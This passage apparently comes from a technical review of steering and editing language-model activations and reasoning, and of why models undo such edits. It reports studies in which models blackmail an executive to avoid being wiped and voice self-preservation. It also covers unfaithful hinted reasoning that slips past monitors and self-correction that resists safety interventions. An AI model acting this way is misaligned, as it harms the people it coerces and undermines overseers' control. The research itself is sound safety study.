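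The model also needs enough tokens left to use the correction. *PIVOT* (2026) studies this in training, where a stronger teacher model guides a student's solutions. On the puzzle game Minesweeper, the student's average accuracy was 14.81% when the teacher guided the start of the solution. It rose to 19.25% when the student first wrote 512 tokens of its own, but fell to 12.50% when it first wrote 2,048. Guidance after 2,048 tokens more often left the student with too few tokens to revise its reasoning and finish. These scores measure what the student learned from many corrected solutions, so they don't establish the best moment to correct a single answer.

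## Why do strong or abrupt edits push a model outside its normal states?

Ordinary text produces only a small fraction of the values that a residual-stream activation could take. According to the activation-manifold hypothesis, natural activations lie on or near a low-dimensional region called the activation manifold. Training fits the later layers to activations from that region. It doesn't determine how they process activations outside it, so the result of an edit that moves an activation outside is hard to predict.

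A strong edit can push an activation outside the model's normal states because it moves the activation a long way. Adding a fixed vector moves the activation in a straight line, and moving far enough that way leaves any region of limited size. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation itself. An edit that abruptly replaces part of an activation can land outside the normal states without moving it far, because it may combine parts that never occur together.

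### The shape of the natural region

Natural activations have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, made synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones and passed both through the same layers. The natural activations usually grew longer from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones often shrank. At the layer that separated them best, comparing growth alone was enough to identify the natural activation in 96.5% of pairs for Qwen, 98.3% for Llama and 99.7% for OLMo. An edited activation can therefore look normal by mean and covariance and still be off-distribution.

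The region of normal states may also be curved. Suppose the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle. A straight line from Monday to a day on the far side passes near the centre, where no day's activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the curve kept outputs close to them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar difference in next-token predictions.

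### The coordinate-swap proof

Researchers often study a model by replacing part of its activation on one input with part of its activation on another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that the resulting activation can fall outside the model's normal range of states even when both original activations are within it.

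In the simplest version, natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The source activation is c + u and the target is c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. The swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target:

edited activation = c + (u₁, v₂)

The edited activation's distance from the centre is √(u₁² + v₂²). If the source is at the right-hand edge of the disc, so u = (r, 0), and the target is at the top, so v = (0, r), the edited activation is c + (r, r). This is √2 · r, or about 1.41r, from the centre. Both coordinates occur in natural activations, but never together, because the combination lies outside the disc.

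That example is the worst case. If both points are chosen at random from the whole disc, about 9% of swaps land outside it, rising to half if both are chosen from the edge. In a ball of any number of dimensions, a swap between two points can never land more than 1.41r from the centre, because each point contributes at most r. Combining more points can go further, up to 10r if each of 100 coordinates comes from a different point.

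Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every possible swap. If every swap stays inside, then swapping one coordinate at a time can build any combination of the permitted values, so the region must be a box. Natural activations would form such a box only if the value of one coordinate placed no limits on the others. The theorem guarantees that some swaps leave any other convex region, but not how many do or how far they go.

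### Divergence in real models

Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of edit in language models:

- They added a mean-difference vector to activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts and at four token positions.
- They replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.
- They used Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a subspace that carries one variable in a task, and swapped the contents of that subspace between 1,000 pairs of inputs.

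Earth mover's distance is the least average distance that the points in one collection must travel to match another. For all three edits, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. This is striking for the second edit, a reconstruction, because it is supposed to change nothing. The experiments used different tasks and layers, so they don't show which method diverges most.

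They also do not show that the divergence did any harm. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts a disagreement about whether it does for reconstructions. Gurnee found that a reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random error of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim found that reconstruction errors were not unusually damaging when compared with more realistic errors.

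### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless when later layers don't read it. If a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the output stays the same. A layer that reads only the sum of two numbers, for example, cannot register an edit that adds 3 to one and subtracts 3 from the other. Grant and colleagues extend this to everything after the edit, so v is harmless if it leaves the final output unchanged for every activation under study. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim, though. The same edit could mislead a researcher who is studying an intermediate component that reads only one of the two numbers.

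Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive in that context. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which three units take a four-number activation as input. The network classifies the activation as class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural examples, and the vector from the class B mean to the class A mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

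| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, example 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B examples into A, but this doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. In the first case, steering works only through unit 3, which no natural example activates. The strength is only 1, the distance between the class means, so hidden pathways can be a problem even when edits are not extreme. Also, an average of natural activations may not behave like a natural activation. The mean of the two A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network does not classify it as A.

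An edit can also cause a dormant change, which appears only in contexts the test didn't cover. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third possible answer, C, to the same network. With the steered first example, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without steering, it answers C only above 1.25. A test that used only low context values would miss the change.

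### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, try to explain the decline in capability at high strengths by distance from the manifold. For each prompt, they take one completion that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these completions probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

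Preference measures which of the two the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to write either. Xu and colleagues assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold. They represent this reliability, or validity, at steering strength m by

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity falls much, and p sets how steeply it falls. Each has one value for positive strengths and another for negative ones. The model then predicts

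preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept and the other letters are constants. Steering affects utility only through D, but it affects preference both through D and directly through αm.

Suppose that m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and α = 1, and that β and b are zero.

| Strength m | Validity D | Preference |
|---|---|---|
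| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Preference rises up to a strength of 2, then falls because the loss of validity outweighs the effect of the added strength. With other values of p, preference can level off or keep rising.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets, for steering vectors and for two kinds of weight change. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 in most cases and never below 0.83. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the data mostly rise or fall smoothly, which makes a close fit easier to get. Curves fitted to the training examples did not always predict the test examples. For steering vectors, R² for preference ranged from −0.14 to 0.99, where a negative value means the curve predicted worse than always guessing the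 average. For weight changes, it fell as low as −12.

The bigger weakness is that Xu and colleagues never measured distance from the manifold. They inferred validity from the same outputs that validity was meant to explain. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts a decline on both sides of zero strength, and it has no manifold, so a good fit can't show that leaving the manifold caused the decline.

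Utility can also fall without the text getting worse, because a coherent answer that differs from both prepared completions lowers the score. In some experiments a small push raised utility, which fits poorly with a theory in which unsteered activations should already be close to optimal.

### Is the norm or the direction to blame?

Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two by writing the steered activation as

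y = βr · (γs + √(1 − γ²) · v)

Here r is the activation's original norm, s is the unit vector in the concept direction, and v is the unit vector along the part of the activation orthogonal to s. The alignment γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and s, and β multiplies the norm.

Probes on seven models suggest that the models encode concepts mainly in the direction of their activations rather than their length. On one sentiment dataset, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate with the full activations, 92.4% with the activations scaled to length one, and 53.4% with the lengths alone.

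Aparin and Gaintseva then steered every token at the layer three quarters of the way through each model, varying the norm while holding the alignment fixed. The table shows each steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered model's. Because the passages are real text, a model can't lower this score by repeating itself.

| Alignment γ | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
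|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Most of the damage comes from the change in direction. With the norm unchanged, increasing the alignment from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the multiple from 1.71 to 151.8. The norm also matters at high alignments, where increasing it by 20% does less damage than leaving it unchanged. The 20% increase was the best setting in all 70 comparisons at an alignment of 0.7, but it was also the largest tested, so the best value may be higher. The choice among the four norms changed the target behaviour by at most 2.5 percentage points.

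Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that turning an activation toward a concept at a fixed norm leaves less room for the activation's other content. At an alignment of 0.7, the component at right angles to the concept shrinks to 71% of the activation's norm. Ordinary addition leaves that component intact and increases the norm, by about 40% if the activation starts at right angles to the concept. When they chose the amount to add separately for each token to reach the same alignment, addition did much less damage than turning at a fixed norm.

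However, the evidence on norms is not entirely consistent. When the same vector was added to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference. The tokens then varied widely in alignment, which may have mattered more than their norms.

In a test that isolates direction more cleanly, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the alignment fixed but rotated the remaining component v towards another direction. A rotation of about 6 degrees raised perplexity by 5–6%, and one of about 11 degrees raised it by 22–23%. At the larger angle, the increase was 15–21% for random directions but 32–43% for directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. Every edit at a given angle moved the activation equally far, so distance alone doesn't determine the damage. But the averages come from only two to four cases of each kind.

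In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also held the norm fixed. They turned activations at an early layer towards various directions and measured the change near the end of the network. Small turns had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. On one measure, the most sensitive direction produced about 70 times the response of the least sensitive. Directions associated with a concept, such as wealth or gender, reached this point at a smaller angle than mixtures of two such directions. The difference was small, as their typical estimate implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs only about a 5% larger push. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses differences in sensitivity to choose edits that disturb the model less.

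### Unnatural combinations and accumulated errors

An edit can have an ordinary norm and use only natural parts, and still fail because those parts don't occur together naturally. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network subtracts one number from another, and the two are always equal in natural activations. They cancel, so neither affects the network's decision. If an edit replaces one of them with a natural value from another input, they no longer cancel, and the decision can reverse.

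Finlayson and colleagues tested combinations of values on a larger scale by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations. Each value still came from a natural activation, but the shuffled activations lacked the pattern of growth found around natural ones. This shows that unnatural combinations caused the unusual internal behaviour, but not that they cause bad text.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps parts of the key-value cache between a base model and its fine-tuned version, then evaluates the finished text. In tasks where a language model judged the text, average coherence was 97–99 out of 100, about the same as without swapping. But in a task that involved converting sentences into a structured format, swaps in one direction produced endless repetition in 41% of answers for Qwen3.5, 34% for Llama and 17% for Qwen2.5. Each part came from a working model, so combining them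 is a plausible cause of the repetition.

Errors can also build up as the model writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of repeated activation steering can grow across layers and tokens. Even in an unsteered model, repetition can sustain itself through the cache. *LoopGuard* (2026) found that some attention heads lock onto the most recent text, which makes the model repeat it.

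Repeated edits don't always accumulate into damage, however. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to reduce expressions of doubt. The steering still removed 99–100% of detected doubt at the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, changed neither doubt nor repetition. *VERS* also cites work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Edit frequency may explain the difference, but testing this would require using the same vector, model and task at both frequencies.

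### Outside without harm, inside with harm

A model can leave its normal states without producing a bad result, and bad results can also occur within those states. Increasing the norm of strongly steered activations by 20% made them longer than the originals but improved the model's predictions. In audio generation, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) acknowledges that steering gives later layers a signal they never received in training. But layers that rescale their inputs reduce this mismatch, and at well-chosen strengths the sound quality was no worse than with other methods.

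The most exact definition of "outside" is that no prompt can produce the activation, but an edit can meet this definition without doing harm. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an activation steered with a difference-of-means vector almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so they produce isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. This is as true of a tiny, harmless shift as of a destructive one, and the theorem doesn't establish how close the steered activation is to the nearest natural one.

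An edit can also stay inside the natural region and still cause unwanted behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues found that activations from refusals and from compliant answers occupy separate areas in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving just one token's activation into the refusal area made the model refuse a harmless request. A check for off-distribution activations would not catch this error, because the state is normal for a refusal even though it is wrong for that request.

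### What a successful edit proves

If steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, then activations along that direction can cause the behaviour, but the model may not normally produce it that way. In its summary of earlier work, *Activation Flow* (2026) reports that a vector that changes a behaviour may be poor at detecting that behaviour. Different vectors at the same layer can also have the same effect to a first approximation, so successful steering with one vector doesn't show that the model itself uses that one.

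Mishra and colleagues compared steering with prompting by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 64 examples of answers to requests it would normally refuse. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But as the number of examples grew, its activations moved further from the steered ones. The two methods produced similar behaviour through different internal states, so the ease of changing a behaviour by steering is poor evidence that a prompt could change it as easily.

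Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far edited activations diverge from natural ones and test their edits in varied contexts. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies networks that plan routes, reports some related figures. At the highest steering strength, the edit was half as long as the original activation, and the edited activation had a 16% larger norm and a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original. These figures measure how much the edit changed the activation, but even a small change can move an activation outside the natural region.

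Grant and colleagues propose a more direct check. Researchers find the natural activations nearest to the edited one, fit a flat surface through them and measure the edited activation's offset from that surface. They then add the same offset to many other natural activations and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the offset is probably harmless, at least in the contexts they tested.

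## Why do models sometimes ignore or undo an intervention?

An edit leaves most of the model's context unchanged, including the prompt and the earlier text, so whatever made an outcome likely before the edit may still make it likely afterwards. The model can ignore an inserted sentence, argue against it, or regenerate what the edit removed. These corrections happen in the text, over several sentences or pages, whereas the self-repair described earlier happens between layers while the model computes a single token.

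In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 models answered factual questions. Some tried to correct themselves. For example, when the replacement word was "canoe", Gemma 4 31B answered a question about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 12–48% still gave the right answer. The dose was large because the program kept replacing words even while the models were trying to correct themselves.

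### Sentences the model could have written itself

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared the two in a scenario where the model plays a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive will wipe the assistant and is having an affair, and models sometimes respond by blackmailing the executive. The paper also tested a related whistleblowing scenario.

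The researchers tried to deter this behaviour by inserting a sentence into the reasoning, such as one that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For on-policy edits, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

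Off-policy sentences had very little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar whether the researchers edited the most influential positions or random ones.

They also classified how the reasoning changed immediately after each insertion:

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
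|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan at similar rates. The difference was mostly that it acknowledged resampled sentences more often without changing course. These local effects therefore don't explain the large gap in final decisions. A changed plan is also not necessarily a better one. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model dropped an idea about Kyle's passcode and considered exposing Kyle's behaviour to colleagues instead.

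A model receives the same tokens whoever wrote them, so resampled sentences must be more effective because of what they say or how well they fit. Style is an unlikely explanation, because sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones. Fit with the argument in progress is more plausible. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed a far-fetched scheme for getting the passcode through Kyle's lover. The model then abandoned the scheme and turned to writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown. A general remark such as "But I'm not sure" gives the model much less to respond to.

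The advantage of resampling may not extend to every task. On MATH problems, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

Resampling also works only if the model would sometimes write the wanted sentence. If 2% of samples express the right meaning, the program needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. If the model never expresses it, the only option is to insert text from outside the model, which can work, as the early safety phrases in SafeThink did.

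### Why deleting a sentence once is not enough

*Thought Anchors* measured a sentence's importance by replacing the sentence and comparing the final answers. But a model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later, and the final answer then changes little.

Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of continuations when a certain plan is in its reasoning. A researcher deletes the plan, but 80% of the new continuations reintroduce it, and 90% of those still end in blackmail. The other 20% never mention the plan, and 30% of those end in blackmail. The overall blackmail rate falls only from 90% to 78%, although it falls by 60 points when the plan does not return.

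Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is roughly how many times they have to intervene before its content stops coming back:

1. Resample the reasoning from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, resample again from that new sentence.
4. Stop when no close match appears, and count the rounds that the idea survived.

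They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns. For each of four reasoning models, they applied both measures to 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the outcome (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Under the simpler measure, every kind of sentence had seemed roughly equally important.

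However, the stricter measure may exaggerate the importance of plans because it selects continuations by what happens later. A model that has already decided on a polite appeal is unlikely to write a blackmail plan, so the missing plan could be a result of the decision instead of its cause. This problem doesn't explain the low score for self-preservation. Inserting statements about self-preservation also had almost no effect, which supports the conclusion that they did not cause the blackmail.

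Because models can be resilient to edits, a program that deletes an unwanted step from a chain of reasoning also has to check whether the idea comes back.

### Small biases that escape correction

A model may correct one conspicuous sentence but follow a long series of slightly biased ones. Macar and colleagues showed this by copying reasoning from a prompt with a hint to the same prompt without the hint.

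Researchers gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the hinted answer was always wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after each sentence, appended the text up to that point to the prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations.

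The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was transplanted. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The biased steps were apparently ordinary enough that the model continued from them even when nothing in the prompt supported them. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less common, so it may have worked partly by suppressing backtracking.

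Some increase was inevitable, because every chain had been chosen for ending in the hinted answer and the later cuts included more of the argument for it. But the increase was gradual, unlike in the critical windows described earlier, where the likely answer changes within a few tokens. A monitor that looks for one bad sentence could therefore miss this kind of influence.

### Recovering from unhelpful thoughts

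Inserting a longer passage tests whether a model can return to the question after its reasoning has gone wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models' reasoning with four kinds of text:

- uninformative rambling, with no details of the problem
- irrelevant reasoning about a different question
- misdirecting reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) when the question asks for p(8)
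- incorrect reasoning about the right question, ending in a wrong answer

The models then continued reasoning and answered questions in mathematics, science and programming. The main tests used five R1-Distill models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked directly, but they performed badly when their own reasoning began with the same thoughts. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

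Larger models did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant thoughts. With only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought inserted, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The s1.1 and EXAONE Deep model families showed a similar pattern. With the full chain inserted, accuracy hardly varied with size.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that in 28 it continued the irrelevant thought. It re-evaluated its reasoning in 29 of the 30, but only checked steps within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect or full-length misdirecting thoughts raised accuracy by 15–34 points, but accuracy was still no more than about half its normal level. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

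von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They took correct chains of reasoning from nine models and edited them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Their seven edits included a false fact, a wrong step, a passage from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. The models usually recovered, and larger ones generally did so more reliably.

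The results probably disagree mainly because the edits fall at different points. Yang and colleagues put the unhelpful thought at the beginning, before the model had written anything about the real question. von Recum and colleagues mostly changed one step in a chain of reasoning that had been going well, so the model had some of its own work to return to. Their earlier edits also did more harm than their later ones. In addition, they used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes recovery easier.

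When a model's reasoning is edited, one study attributes much of its recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its meaning but removed the hesitant wording, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. Accuracy fell more consistently after paraphrasing than after any other edit, including those that introduced false facts.

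In a test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points when the edit came 10% of the way through, and by 6.7 points at 90%. After a wrong step, it added less than one point, because the models already recovered from most single wrong steps. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that their phrase helped most after wrong reasoning, but the incorrect thoughts in their study ended with a final answer, so the phrase reopened a finished solution.

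Models that recover from an intervention and answer correctly still produce longer reasoning. For the median model, an inserted Wikipedia passage made the reasoning 158% longer, and an inserted wrong step made it 16% longer.

### Undoing an edit without identifying it

The evidence mostly suggests that models reverse edits without recognising them as tampering. In Cetoli's tests, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, the user's question or a joke by the model.

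Reasoning models are only slightly better at detecting changes to their reasoning when warned. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that their reasoning might have been altered, and altered half the chains. The models' accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly above it, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain. Models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

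In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model reverses an inserted position separately from whether it recognises that it didn't write the inserted text. They used harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning in favour of the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In about half of these, it still said it had written the inserted text when asked.

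A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model recognised that the text was not its own, while a conflict with its usual preference mainly affected whether it returned to that preference. A model with a strong preference for one answer can therefore undo an edit without detecting it. With the most favourable prompting, though, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered thoughts.

### Recovering while the steering continues

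A steering vector can act on every token, whereas an inserted sentence is added once and stays in the context. To recover from steering, a model has to stay on topic while the vector is still being applied. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* calls this recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR).

The researchers asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. A judge split each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. A response counted as ESR if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

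When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, each improved in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses included a restart. In one case, Llama began answering a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a new answer that scored 75 but still mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant law from optics.

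Only one model showed the effect clearly, so the experiment doesn't show whether size, architecture or training explains it. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed cases where a model drifted back to the subject without one.

ESR was most common when steering strength was just below the threshold, at a distance of about 0.3 standard deviations of the thresholds across features. Weaker steering gives the model little to correct, and stronger steering makes its output too repetitive or incoherent for it to recover. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because only about two of roughly 226 responses (1.0%) showed ESR there.

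#### Reacting to the text or resisting the vector

A model might restart its answer because of the steering vector itself, or just because the answer so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its reply and let it continue without steering.

Without steering, the model corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, against 2–3% in matched runs with steering. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text alone can therefore cause a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

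Another control examined what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few sentences on the subject, these might be enough to keep it there. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes, using a simpler relevance score:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text beforehand | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
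| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. For the rest, the paper suggests that the correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or may involve internal mechanisms that resist the vector. Selection could also explain part of it. The paper counts an episode as ESR only if the later attempt scored higher, so the natural text comes from successful corrections, while the matched continuations include failures. A fairer comparison would restart the model from its own correction and sample several new continuations.

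Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to ESR. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. But most restarts remained, and not all of the 26 features appear to detect off-topic text.

#### Can a model learn to resist?

Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

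Training was less successful. Llama-3.1-8B learned from synthetic examples to restart more often, but the same proportion of restarts improved the answer. The model may have learned the wording of a correction without becoming better at correcting. The training did not include active steering, and including it might have changed the result.

Training a model to detect a steering vector doesn't make it resist the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when a steering vector was present, and they detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts they had not seen in training. But on a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before the training.

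### Protection or interference?

Self-correction could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations or reasoning, but it could also weaken an intervention meant to make the model safer. The ESR paper points out that the model cannot distinguish tampering from a safety intervention.

The protection is limited at present. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly recovered in fewer than 4% of its steered responses, and strong steering prevents recovery altogether. Models also recover unreliably during reasoning when the attack comes first. Yang and colleagues inserted a harmful request into a model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless question, and the smallest model in each family resisted best. R1-Distill models showed the opposite pattern when the same request came in the user's message, so safety in one place did not carry over to the other.

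Models probably interfere less with helpful steering than the ESR results suggest. The researchers deliberately chose vectors that were unrelated to the question and concrete enough to make the change of subject obvious. Steering towards politeness or honesty would usually keep the answer on topic, so the model would be less likely to restart. This is a guess, because the paper did not test safety-related vectors.

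Edits to a model's reasoning can fail because models tend to return to whatever the rest of their context and training favour. This tendency helps when an attacker inserts a bad argument into the reasoning of a model that was already likely to behave well, but it can also undo edits meant to improve a model's behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, ethical objections that researchers wrote by hand into the model's reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

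## Are gradual interventions better than abrupt ones?

Published comparisons often favour gradual methods over plain steering. But most of these methods also change other things, such as which tokens are steered or the final activation, and those changes could explain the improvement. The different meanings of "gradual" also need separate tests, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

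In the simplest sense, a gradual intervention is a weaker one, which is just a lower dose. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 23 methods, stronger interventions generally produced both more control and more side effects. Some weak edits improved abilities they weren't meant to affect. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these improvements, so they came from the particular direction of the edit rather than its low strength.

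### Moving part of the way to a target

Transport methods use a map T to assign each activation a destination, then move the activation a fraction λ of the way there. T is chosen to move the activations as little as possible overall.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on toxic texts and 5, 6 and 7 on harmless ones. The optimal transport map pairs the values in order, so T(a) = 0.5a + 5. Adding the difference in means, which is 4, would send 4 to 8, beyond every harmless value. The map sends it to 7, and setting λ = 0.5 moves it only halfway, to 5.5. Values of λ above 1 overshoot, and at λ = 2 all three toxic values land on 10.

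Giving an intervention a destination has not reliably improved results. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists overall AxBench scores for steering at layer 20 of a small and a larger Gemma model. AcT, the transport method of Rodríguez and colleagues, scored 0.144 and 0.270, below the 0.178 and 0.322 of a difference-of-means vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) tested LinEAS, a newer version of AcT that trains the maps for all layers together. Under the same limits on lost ability, LinEAS reduced toxicity more than an added vector in only one of three models.

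#### Steering to a target projection

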